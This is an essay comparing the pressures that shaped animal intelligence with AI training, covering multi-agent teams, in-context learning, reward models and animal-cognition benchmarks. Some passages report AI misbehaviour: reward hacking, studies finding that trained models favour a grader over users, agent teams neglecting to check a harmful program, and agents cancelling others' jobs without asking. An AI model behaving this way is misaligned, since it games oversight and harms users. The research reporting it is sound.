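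But a team also generates more text than one agent. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as much as the team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage. Eight agents working separately, with a selector to choose the best answer, reached average scores similar to the team's. The team's clearest benefit was speed, since it reached similar scores about three times sooner than the single agent. The similar average scores agree with *TeamTR* (2026), which cites evaluations in which teams often did worse than one strong model that made several attempts and kept the best.

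One difficulty is working out which agent deserves credit. Suppose a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions, and luck affects each contribution equally and independently. If everyone receives the team's score, the share of the luck in an agent's reward that comes from its teammates is

(n − 1) ÷ n

for a team of n agents, or two thirds with three agents and eight ninths with nine. An agent that did badly may get a high reward because the others did well.

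The evidence is mixed on whether agents perform better when credit reflects what each one contributed. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a main agent and its helpers trained together to find obscure facts on the web. When they shared credit, training lowered their accuracy to 71.00%. When credit reflected how useful each helper's report had been, accuracy rose to 73.49%. But *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in teams of three. Training improved accuracy by 3.3 to 4.6 points, and shared reward did at least as well as the more precise signals.

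These teams are also a poor imitation of the social life that may have shaped ravens or chimpanzees. Hahn, Sergiou and their co-authors argued that group life favours intelligence when companions differ and have conflicting interests. The Avalon agents had different roles but shared one set of weights and one reward, so in that respect they were more like workers in an insect colony than rivals in a troop. Duéñez-Guzmán and his co-authors point out that when natural groups become this unified, their members often become simpler, and that some specialised insect castes have smaller brains.

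### Social interaction as a path to human-like AI

Duéñez-Guzmán's team nevertheless think that social interaction could lead to human-like AI. They start from the observation that what a system can learn depends on how rich its data are. A fixed collection of text, however large, has limits. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, that light behaves as a wave.

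An agent that acts in the world can gather new data, but in a small, stable world it soon settles into repeating the same actions. Other learners prevent this by changing its environment. If each innovation creates the conditions for the next, learning need not stop. On this view, human culture grew this way, and today's language models learn from what that culture produced.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want to combine competition with lasting relationships, learning from others, and groups that organise their members toward shared goals, because they do not think competition alone is enough. They admit that each of these has had only partial success in AI, and that existing multi-agent systems still fail to build on their innovations indefinitely. Copying can even slow progress, because agents that copy can outcompete the inventors when inventing takes a lot of time or resources.

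However, training single models on text and tasks has so far produced much more capable systems than training many agents together. The best self-play results with language models came from models already trained on huge amounts of human writing. In the GameSmith experiment, imitating a teacher helped far more than self-play did, even when the teacher was solving ordinary problems. Nobody has shown that agents can reach a comparable level of general reasoning from social interaction alone.

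Zarov's team note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that made the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that many agents can produce a major result by working together, but it doesn't show that social pressure during training made each agent more intelligent.

Defenders of the social path can point out that human text is the product of a social species, but a model can benefit from the results of social life without going through it. Their stronger argument is that models may eventually exhaust what human writing can teach them and need new data. A model's own output is a limited source, because training on it repeatedly tends to remove rare cases and make the output narrower. Interaction with other agents could supply new data, but so could experiments, computer-checked proofs and other tasks that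 a single agent can attempt.

A fair test would train the same model alone and with other learning agents, using equal computing power and equally varied tasks, and then compare the two versions on problems unlike those in either kind of training. *SPIRAL* comes close for games. It compares self-play with training against a fixed opponent, and self-play does better. But it does not include the most important comparison, a model trained alone on a wide range of problems with the same computing power.

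## Which of these pressures have counterparts in AI training

Neither a language model's training objective nor natural selection directly rewards social skill, foraging or tool use. Natural selection favors only traits that lead to more offspring. For New Caledonian crows, the pressure to use tools comes from the forest, where some grubs live in holes that a beak can't reach. A crow that makes a hooked twig can eat more of these grubs and so raise more chicks.

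A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, whatever the text is about. If the text records a negotiation, the next offer depends on what each side wants, so a model that captures this predicts better. A list of random digits has no pattern that would help the model predict the next one. A pressure missing from the training objective may therefore still come from the data and the tasks, which are the model's environment, so these have to be examined too.

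### How a reward selects for something it does not mention

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, shows how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, where each attempt at a task is repeated in proportion to its reward, it is

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model is rewarded only for its answers and consults a second source in 40% of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.75 and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.6. The covariance between consulting a second source and reward is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing this by the average reward gives 0.06 ÷ 0.6 = 0.1, so the share of attempts that consult a second source rises from 40% to 50%.

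*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a simple artificial case where every quantity could be calculated exactly, traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, much as the equation predicted. The reward depended on a separate quality of each action, so a trait could spread just by accompanying that quality. A trait that spreads in training may therefore be a by-product of selection for something else, as larger brains were in the model of human evolution in which selection acted on fertility.

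Selection also depends on which traits or behaviours already exist. In AI training, a useful behaviour that never appears in a model's attempts earns no reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, predicts how much a behaviour will change from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

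### The nearest counterparts

| Pressure on animals | Nearest counterpart in training | What it rewards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | Text about people, and ratings by people | Predicting what people say and producing what they approve of | Companions that the model meets repeatedly and competes with |
| Finding food | Searching documents or the web | Reaching the right answer, often with few searches | Hunger, and a home range to learn over years |
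| Tool use | Running code and calling other programs | A correct result after several steps | Objects to handle, and a body that limits how |
| Changing environments | Varied texts and tasks | Working out the present task from the input | Changes that can kill a slow learner |
| Learning from others | Imitating human text and other models' answers | Reproducing what others wrote | Choosing whom to learn from, and watching them act |

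Of these pressures, learning from others has the counterpart that supplies the most training data. A model trained on human text is learning socially in the broad sense used for animals, which includes learning from what others leave behind. In the 2018 model of cultural brains, copying was favored only after solitary learners had built up a stock of knowledge, and people have built up that stock for language models. But developers usually choose which text a model imitates, whereas a young animal has to choose which adult to copy and goes hungry if it chooses badly. The evidence for a counterpart to changing environments is better, because researchers have varied the training data directly and measured the effect.

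### Varied data and in-context learning

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from its input without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given five invented words and their meanings can use them in a sentence. Training, by contrast, changes the weights over many small steps. The weights are roughly comparable to what an animal inherits, and the input to what it experiences during its life.

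In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models can learn from examples in their input when nobody designed their training objective to produce this ability. They trained models on drawings of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. A model saw eight labeled drawings and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels. In some sequences, called "bursty", the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times, so the model could also find its label in the input.

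The test used two characters that the model had never seen, with four labelled examples of each. The labels were assigned at random, so the model could get the answer only from the input. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, passed only if the training data had both bursty sequences and many characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved their in-context learning, as did giving each character several possible labels and picking one at random for each sequence.

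The last condition closely matches Stephens's conditions for learning in animals, since the right answer changes between sequences but stays the same within one. If a character has five equally likely labels, a memorised label is right 20% of the time, while the label in the input is always right. The effect of many characters is closer to Dridi and Lehmann's model, in which many possible situations favour learning. Memorising labels is slow when each character is rare, and a rare character that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

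In most of these experiments, models that became better at learning from the input became worse at remembering fixed labels. Models kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, and balanced them best when the characters were about as unevenly distributed as words are in many languages. With that distribution, they memorised the most common characters but never the rare ones.

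The ability depended on the network's design as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that takes in a sequence one item at a time, failed to acquire it from the same data even with the same number of weights. Inherited structure similarly limits what a selection pressure can produce in animals.

Later experiments varied the number of tasks. According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), work from 2023 found that a transformer could only memorise its training tasks when their variety was below a threshold, but acquired a general ability to learn from its input when the variety was above it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 8 to 1,024 tasks. Each task was a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. Throughout a million training steps, the model's predictions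 closely matched one of four strategies, two that relied on memorised tasks and two that could handle new ones.

The ability can also be temporary. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* reports that the general solution appears first and later gives way to one specialised for the training tasks. The general solution lasts longer when the tasks are more varied. The reason lies in how much training the specialised solution needs. Its error above the lowest possible level is roughly

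extra error = P ÷ (2 × N)

where P is how many numbers it takes to describe all the tasks and N is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has trained on. If P is 10,000 and N is a million, the extra error is 0.005. With ten times as many tasks of the same size, the model needs ten times as much training to specialise equally well.

Variety can mean more tasks of one kind or more kinds of task. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the two and cites an experiment on the second. Models trained on a mixture of straight lines and different curves got through an early period of slow progress sooner than models trained on only one kind. The suggested explanation is that mixing makes the structure shared by the tasks easier to learn. Theorists have not worked out in general when mixing helps.

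### A direct test of the biological prediction

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested the comparison with evolution directly in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. Biologists expect flexible traits to evolve where conditions vary and animals have reliable cues about them. Water fleas, for instance, grow a protective helmet and a tail spine only when they detect chemicals from a predator. The team therefore varied how stable the training task was and how reliable the input cues were.

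In one experiment, a small transformer saw ten points on a wave and had to predict another. The wave's height and position changed from one training step to the next:

new settings = α × previous settings + (1 − α) × random settings

When α is near 1, the wave hardly changes. Adding random noise to the ten points made the cues less reliable. To find out what a trained model relied on, the team gave it points from an unrelated wave, so that its input implied one answer and its training another. They then calculated

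reliance on the input = E ÷ (E + F)

where E is the prediction's error compared with the answer from training and F its error compared with the answer from the input. If E is 9 and F is 1, the score is 0.9, which means that the model relied mostly on its input.

As the biological account predicts, models relied on their input when the wave changed a lot and the points were accurate, and on their weights when the wave was almost constant. A second experiment, with labelled characters, gave broadly similar results, except that models kept using the labels in the input when these were always right, even if no character's label ever changed.

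An animal in such a stable environment should lose the ability to learn, because the brain tissue needed for learning uses energy. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may keep the ability because doing so takes almost no extra resources, or because memorising so many labels is too hard. Either way, a network can become a flexible learner under conditions that would favour fixed habits in an animal.

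The order of learning also depended on the task. With characters in a stable environment, models first used their input and later moved towards memory, but with moderately stable waves they did the reverse. The team explains that models first learn whichever method is easier to learn, even if the other eventually works better.

These results establish cause and effect in small models, which comparisons of wild species cannot do. But the networks had only four layers and the tasks were artificial, so the results do not establish how much of a large model's flexibility comes from varied data. The ability is also narrower than an animal's. A scrub jay that finds its crickets rotting can use that knowledge at its next store of food, but a model loses what it learns from its input when the input ends, unless it saves notes or someone trains it further.

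### Tasks that need search and tools

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that need a search engine or other programs. These tasks look like counterparts of foraging and tool use. The model has to take several steps in the right order, and the reward often comes only at the end, as it does for a chimpanzee cracking a nut.

Success on such a task does not show which skill improved. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studied search agents whose accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points with reinforcement learning. It divided their work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query and giving the final answer. The trained model and its untrained version then worked through each question together, with each role assigned to one or the other, giving 16 possible combinations.

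Researchers can use the combinations to calculate each role's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across every order of switching the roles to the trained version. In a simplified case with two roles, the untrained score is 30. Switching only the first role raises the score to 40, switching only the second leaves it at 30, and switching both raises it to 50. The first role adds 10 points if switched first and 20 if switched second, so its value is 15. By the same calculation, the second role's value is 5.

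Better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the total gain. In larger models and those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from extracting the final answer. Smaller models without earlier instruction training gained more from combining reasoning with better decisions about when to search. The training therefore rewarded successful searches but did little to improve query writing, the part of the task most like knowing where to look. The models were fairly small and answered factual questions, so agents that work for hours with many programs may improve in other ways.

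Tool tasks also leave out much of what biologists think is difficult for animals. A program that a model calls does the same thing each time, whereas a crow has to hold its twig at the right angle. Developers usually supply the tools and explain how to use them. Tasks that require a model to write its own program are closer to toolmaking.

### Human ratings as a social reward

People also judge models directly. A common method is to show a person two answers, ask which is better, and train a second network to give each answer a score that predicts such choices:

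probability that the person prefers A = s(score of A − score of B)

Here s is again an S-shaped function with values from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The scores then serve as rewards for the language model.

Training on human ratings is a social pressure in the sense that success depends on another mind. It rewards a model for anticipating what people find clear, helpful or polite, and also for answers that merely look right to them. But unlike the companions that might select for intelligence in animals, raters don't compete with the model for anything, and the model doesn't deal with the same person for years. The second network, which predicts the ratings, is often fixed while the model learns, so the model can learn to exploit it, as the model in the self-play experiments learned to exploit the habits of a fixed opponent.

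Reward-seeking may be the closest counterpart in AI training to an animal's taking account of an observer. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and then acts on that reasoning. Such a model might consider writing code that only passes the tests, conclude that a grader would notice, and solve the problem properly instead. Reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend, does not require this reasoning. For example, one program scored points by driving a boat in circles, though it had no concept of a grader.

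In July 2026 Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published a way to measure reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run tended more to do what the grader wanted. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whoever judges it, even when users or developers want something else.

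The effect may depend on the model or the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find it when applying the same method to Olmo 3, an openly documented model, before and after reinforcement learning. In both studies, the rewards came mainly from answers that a program could check, so neither result shows how training on human ratings affects a model.

### Selection by developers and users

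Selection continues outside the training of any single network. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count both training and the choices of people who deploy and use agents as selection pressures. They worry that these pressures could favour undesirable behaviour, for instance when agents compete.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this selection both in training and in use. In training, developers can run many copies of a model and keep only those whose actions were rewarded for the next round. In use, a customer may give the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off a copy that broke a rule. The paper represents all of these by how often each action is rewarded in each situation. As with animals, the result depends on which behaviour is kept, whatever the reason.

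Customers' decisions to keep or drop AI systems are the closest counterpart to survival and reproduction, but the resemblance depends on inherited differences. If a customer drops one of a thousand copies with identical weights and instructions, the other 999 stay the same and the next model is unaffected. Selection can produce cumulative change only if the copies differ, perhaps in their saved notes, and later copies or models inherit those differences. Developers pass differences on when they build a new model from the more successful of several versions. They also redesign models deliberately, which natural selection cannot do.

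### Varied training and general strategies

Among animals, general abilities may evolve where many kinds of information are useful. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a similar idea for reinforcement learning. Its mathematical framework for why some traits spread in training predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

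An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains how this could happen. Training in one environment strengthens a local strategy that works there and also a general strategy that works elsewhere. What the model learns about the general strategy carries over to other environments more easily. In a simplified case with n equally similar environments and a fixed amount of training divided among them,

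speed of learning a strategy in each environment = (1 + (n − 1) × t) ÷ n

where t is the share of learning that carries over from one environment to another. Suppose t is 0.2 for the general strategy and 0.01 for local ones. With one environment, both speeds are 1. With 50, the general strategy's speed is 0.22 and a local strategy's is 0.03, so the general one improves about seven times as fast.

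The toy model also assumes that reward-seeking helps with the tasks on average and that skill at it carries over at least as well as local skill. If either assumption is wrong, greater variety might not favour reward-seeking. The model also leaves out any learning the two strategies could share. One reader objected that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore favour careful reasoning, reward-seeking or both. The experiments on o3 and Olmo do not show which, because they compared different amounts of training rather than different degrees of variety.

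Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the argument to other simple goals that would get a model's behaviour selected. Animals are a reason for caution, because they show that a system can pursue something other than what it was selected for. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, but it mostly produced animals that pursue food, safety and mates.

### Death, reproduction and growing up

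Some features of animal life have no close counterpart in AI training. A network does not have to feed itself, avoid predators or find a mate, and it loses no energy when it answers badly. Engineers decide its size before training begins. Most hypotheses about animal intelligence try to explain why a large brain was worth the energy it used. For AI, the question is mainly what developers are willing to pay for.

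Training also differs from evolution in how it produces variation. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) compares gradient descent to selection from one initial supply of random weights. Living populations keep producing new variants, whereas gradient descent can't add variation to a trained network without disturbing what it has already learned. Training a network on a new task can therefore destroy its ability to do an old one, though developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old tasks with new ones. The contrast with evolution applies less to reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing new attempts.

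The animal evidence cannot show that death and reproduction are necessary for intelligence, because every species in it dies and reproduces. There are no cases without them for comparison. In theory, selection requires that some heritable variants spread more than others, and copying rewarded behaviour can achieve that without anything dying. Death and reproduction explain how useful abilities spread among animals, but they do not rule out another process building the same abilities.

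Species differ in whether they grow up among others, so the evidence about this pressure is more informative. Young magpies from larger groups did better on cognitive tests as they got older, and orangutans spend years learning from their mothers. But New Caledonian crows develop basic stick use without a tutor, and most octopuses grow up without parents or companions and still learn to open containers. A social childhood seems to help some species acquire some skills, but it cannot be necessary for every kind of flexible problem solving.

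## Whether AI systems show the animals' abilities

Current AI systems did not evolve, and their training only partly matches the pressures that may have shaped crows and apes. Researchers who compare machines with living minds disagree about which of the animals' abilities these systems should have.

### Three expectations

On one view, we should expect machines to develop the animals' combination of abilities only if something like the pressures of life shapes them. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) defend a softer version in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, arguing that evolution produced flexible problem solvers differently from how engineers now build AI. Living things assemble themselves from parts that solve problems of their own, and they keep reorganising as conditions change. For example, when experimenters gave tadpoles eyes on their tails, the tadpoles could still learn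 from what they saw, although no ancestor had eyes there. Pezzulo and Levin hope to build these properties into future machines. If they are right, today's systems should handle new versions of familiar problems but struggle when the kind of problem changes.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, expect brains and artificial networks to arrive at similar solutions. Their main evidence is that networks trained to recognise objects develop internal activity that predicts the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual system. They explain this by the price of shortcuts. A network can recognise cows by the grass behind them, but it then needs a correction for every setting where the background misleads it. In simplified form, learning the cow's shape is the better solution once

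number of misleading settings > extra cost of learning the shape ÷ cost of each correction

If the shape takes 100 extra units of information to store and each correction takes 5, storing the shape takes less information overall once more than 20 settings need a correction. Dittrich and Kinne therefore predict that systems with varied experience and limited resources will come to rely on whatever stays true across settings. They also expect differences, because brains have to save energy in ways that computers do not. Their evidence concerns vision, so it gives little support for claims about planning or social skill. The similarity between the networks and the monkeys might also arise simply because both see similar images and solve similar tasks.

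Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, suggest that AI systems' abilities will be uneven. They point out that a language model can do physics homework but might not be able to find the classroom. People learn how objects behave by handling them, while a language model learns mostly from text. This suggests that models should do well on problems whose solutions have been written down, and worse on tasks that require acting in a physical space.

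### Physical and causal reasoning

Mecattaf and her or his co-authors tested this in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena whose tasks come from experiments on animals.

The agent has to find rewarding green and yellow balls while avoiding hazards, and the hardest tasks require it to remember hidden objects or use tools. Three leading models of 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) attempted each of 40 tasks three times. They completed some of the simplest, such as fetching visible food, but almost none of the later ones. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 did better on the same tasks.

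The test may have underestimated the models. They moved by writing short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees, then take ten steps", and saw only one picture after each script. A model that turned all the way around could miss a ball it had passed during the turn, while the children could adjust continuously. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns against this kind of mistake, using dogs as an example.

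*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* explains that early experiments cast doubt on whether dogs track hidden objects, but later ones with better measures suggest that they do. The 2024 models were also far less capable than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested newer models on nine tasks from research on rats and mice. The models received each maze or chamber as a map made of text characters. They could step forward, turn left or right, or stay put, and could also keep short notes. Nobody told them the goal, so they had to discover it from rewards and penalties.

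| Success rate | Rodents (approximate) | Best small open model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 78.9% | 68.0% | 86.7% |
| Collecting food from a maze with eight arms without losing track | 70% | 10% | 100% |

The eight-armed maze tests working memory, because the animal has to remember where it has already been. In an easier task, a signal warns of something unpleasant, which the animal can avoid by moving to the other side of a box. Rats manage this about 70% of the time and one open model reached 95%, but most of the leading models scored only 10 to 40%. Bugaud suspects that these models were too cautious to act early.

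The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves, and those animals had several training sessions. Each model's average uses whichever of three map styles gave it the highest score on each task. With only the standard style, scores fall by about 5 to 15 points, which could put Opus 4.7 below the rodents. The results still show that a language model can master an unexplained task from rewards through in-context learning alone.

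Working out the rules of an unfamiliar world is harder. *BabyTheorist* (2026) tests whether a system can do this just by watching. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 to 64% on the first of eight levels, below the 80% needed to pass. A learning program given the world's basic operations in advance cleared all eight levels in one of the simpler settings, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in discovering those operations. These results fit Pezzulo and Levin's expectation that current systems struggle with new kinds of problem.

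Even the newest models are uneven at spatial reasoning. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports results on six sets of questions. Google's Gemini 4 got 98% on one set and 54% on another, while OpenAI's Astra got 96% and 72% on the same two. Each set had only 20 to 50 questions, so small differences mean little, but the 44-point gap between Gemini 4's two scores is large enough to matter.

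### Planning and tool use

Ravens turned down a small reward to keep a tool they would need the next day. CheeseBench has no task like this, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) includes a different kind of planning problem. One agent had to get four people's software fixes into a release before a deadline, but there were too few machines to test them all in time, so it had to give up some fixes to make room for more important ones. Claude Opus 5 delivered 92% of the value of the best possible plan, and Claude Sonnet 5 93%.

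The models can put actions in a sensible order and sacrifice a smaller gain for a larger one. But they could read the deadlines and priorities, or infer them from what people wrote, whereas the ravens had to learn from experience what each object was good for. Human writing also contains many examples of scheduling. A closer copy of the raven experiment would make a model choose an item before any instruction indicated that it would need one.

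Recent tests of physical tool use mostly have models choose tools from pictures. *PhysToolBench* (2025) has more than 1,000 such questions. Some depend on which pan withstands high heat, or on the fact that a remote control needs batteries, and sometimes the right answer is that no available tool will work. *Beyond APIs* (2026) also requires models to list the tools in order of use. In *ToolDex* (2026), a model has to identify every visible tool that could do a job, including unusual ones. Its instructions tell the model not to settle for the most typical tool, whereas the crows that joined two short sticks were given no such hint.

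Choosing a tool from a picture tests what a model knows about tools, but not whether it can handle one. The Animal-AI tasks come closer to testing this because the agent has to move objects and see what happens. Models from 2024 almost always failed the hardest of these tasks, which many of the children tested also found difficult.

### Reading others' beliefs

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models match people on many written tests of theory of mind. It also concludes that some of this success probably comes from test questions that appeared in the training data, and that small changes in format can cause models to fail. Models are often better at describing what someone believes than at acting on that knowledge.

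Games test whether a player can act on such an understanding. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and adapting to what the player seemed to expect. In a second version, some models had to predict the employer's choice, and their prediction determined their move.

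| Player | Average payoff per round | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.545 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | 0.448 |

Without any prompting, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did so only when it had to predict first, which looks like the gap between knowing and doing. But the prediction step also raised Gemini's payoff, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance, so part of the improvement may have come from breaking a rigid habit. Without that step, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek chose to work in fewer than 5% of rounds, which made them easy to exploit.

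The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names. The simplest opponent did not try to predict the player's moves. A more sophisticated one predicted the player's next move from earlier ones, and the most sophisticated took into account that the player might be predicting its moves too. GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

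This is good evidence that a model can adjust to how deeply an opponent reasons, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 does this better than people, because the people had only three seconds for each move. The games also differ from the tests that biologists give animals. A scrub jay that moves its food after another jay has watched it is using, without instructions, what it knows about a rival's view of a real place.

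### Learning from a demonstration

Language models learn from others on a vast scale during training, but animal experiments test more narrowly whether an animal that watches a skilled companion then solves a problem it could not solve alone. Two of the tests above came close to this by adding a worked example to the model's instructions.

In Animal-AI, Mecattaf and colleagues showed the models pictures and scripts from a successful run, which made no clear difference overall. GPT-4o improved on two of the three levels tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse on two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on one and got worse on another. Bugaud gave example runs to a small open model, whose success rate was 30% with them and 47% without. He suggests the model copied the examples instead of adapting to the new task.

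Chimpanzees and even bumblebees did better than these models, but the models were old or small, and each comparison rested on few attempts. The models' examples also came from someone else's run through a different task, whereas the chimpanzees and bees could watch a demonstration on the same box they had to open. These results are too weak to show that current models learn poorly from demonstrations.

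### Agents in groups

An agent that reads an opponent well might still work poorly in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each of these and $500 for each of the other 73, the average comes to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

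Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The share fell by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, by about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and hardly at all for the two least capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

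In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. This is surprising, because with nine agents there are nine chances for someone to check. If each checks independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)⁹

This is about 90% even when p is only 0.23. A team can check less often than one careful agent only if being in a team makes each member much less likely to check. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. When they controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

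Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down what a safe system required. The programmers had been given separate parts of the job, so they were partly following instructions when they stayed within them.

Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served everybody with teams of agents that worked for different people and had to share a scarce resource. The results for Claude Opus 5 are percentages either of the best possible outcome or of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time without leaving another patient unplaced.

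| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software fixes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's details in one call | 83% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar, with details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

Many agents in larger teams did nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. In another setting, agents arranging group meals and trips often completed an order before a colleague's message had reached them. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without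 the block.

Individual skill evidently does not guarantee skill in groups, since the same model could plan for four people but could not reliably agree on a plan with three copies of itself. Some of the missing skill was easy to supply, because the clinic agents could already do the job but lacked a shared rule for doing it. When they received firmer instructions about booking and acting on what they heard, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

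Human groups can also check less than one of their members would alone. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described how people in an emergency feel less responsible for helping when others are present. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to failures within an organisation full of capable people. Humans evolved in groups and still have this problem, so its appearance in teams of AI systems does not show that a lack of social evolution causes it.

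Neither study compared the agents with human teams, which would be the fairest comparison. One person who knew everyone's needs would probably also schedule a clinic better than dozens of people who each knew only their own. The agents also met as strangers and had no reason to protect a reputation, so neither study recreated the lasting relationships that may have favoured intelligence in animals.

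A clearer difference from animals is that the members of these teams were often identical, whereas magpies or chimpanzees in a group differ in age, strength and experience. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine copies of a model that had to spread their requests over shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Giving each copy a different number led the copies to make different choices, which raised the average for a model called Sol from 6.00 jobs to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

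### Human writing and cleaner tests

Language models may succeed because they learned from human writing. Humans have the abilities in the animals' profile, and their writing is full of the products of those abilities, such as plans, explanations, instructions for tools, and stories about what people wrongly believe. A model trained on this writing may acquire the abilities from a species that did face the pressures, so its success does not show that the pressures are unnecessary. Some models have also picked up human quirks. *ENACT* (2025) found that models that process images favour right-handed actions and do worse when the camera's view differs from human vision. Success on CheeseBench may also depend on human writing, because the model learns from the instructions that it is in a behavioural experiment, and people have been writing about rats in mazes for over a century.

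Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling the text a model is trained on. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls this controlled rearing, after experiments in which newborn chicks see only certain kinds of moving object. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with all mentions of deception removed, then test whether each can anticipate a deceptive rival. This would show whether the ability depends on text that mentions deception. But the remaining text would still come from humans, and a model might infer the idea from other stories.

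Systems that learn without human text would be a cleaner test. One is the simple reinforcement learning program in CheeseBench. It scored 98% and 100% on two tasks that required it to link an action to a reward or a warning, but zero on every maze that tested spatial learning. The hide-and-seek agents are another example, but their skills transferred poorly to new tasks. More than 60 teams entered learning programs in the original Animal-AI competition, and the ten best did at least as well as the language models in 2024. Those programs had trained in the same kind of arena, though not on the same tasks.

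A stronger test would compare networks trained alone with networks trained among rivals or skilled demonstrators, all in a varied physical world without text. Researchers would then give the networks unfamiliar tasks from animal experiments. If a network trained alone could plan, use tools and reason about causes, those abilities would not require rivals or demonstrators. If it failed, the cause could be the lack of companions, the network's design or a world that was too simple.
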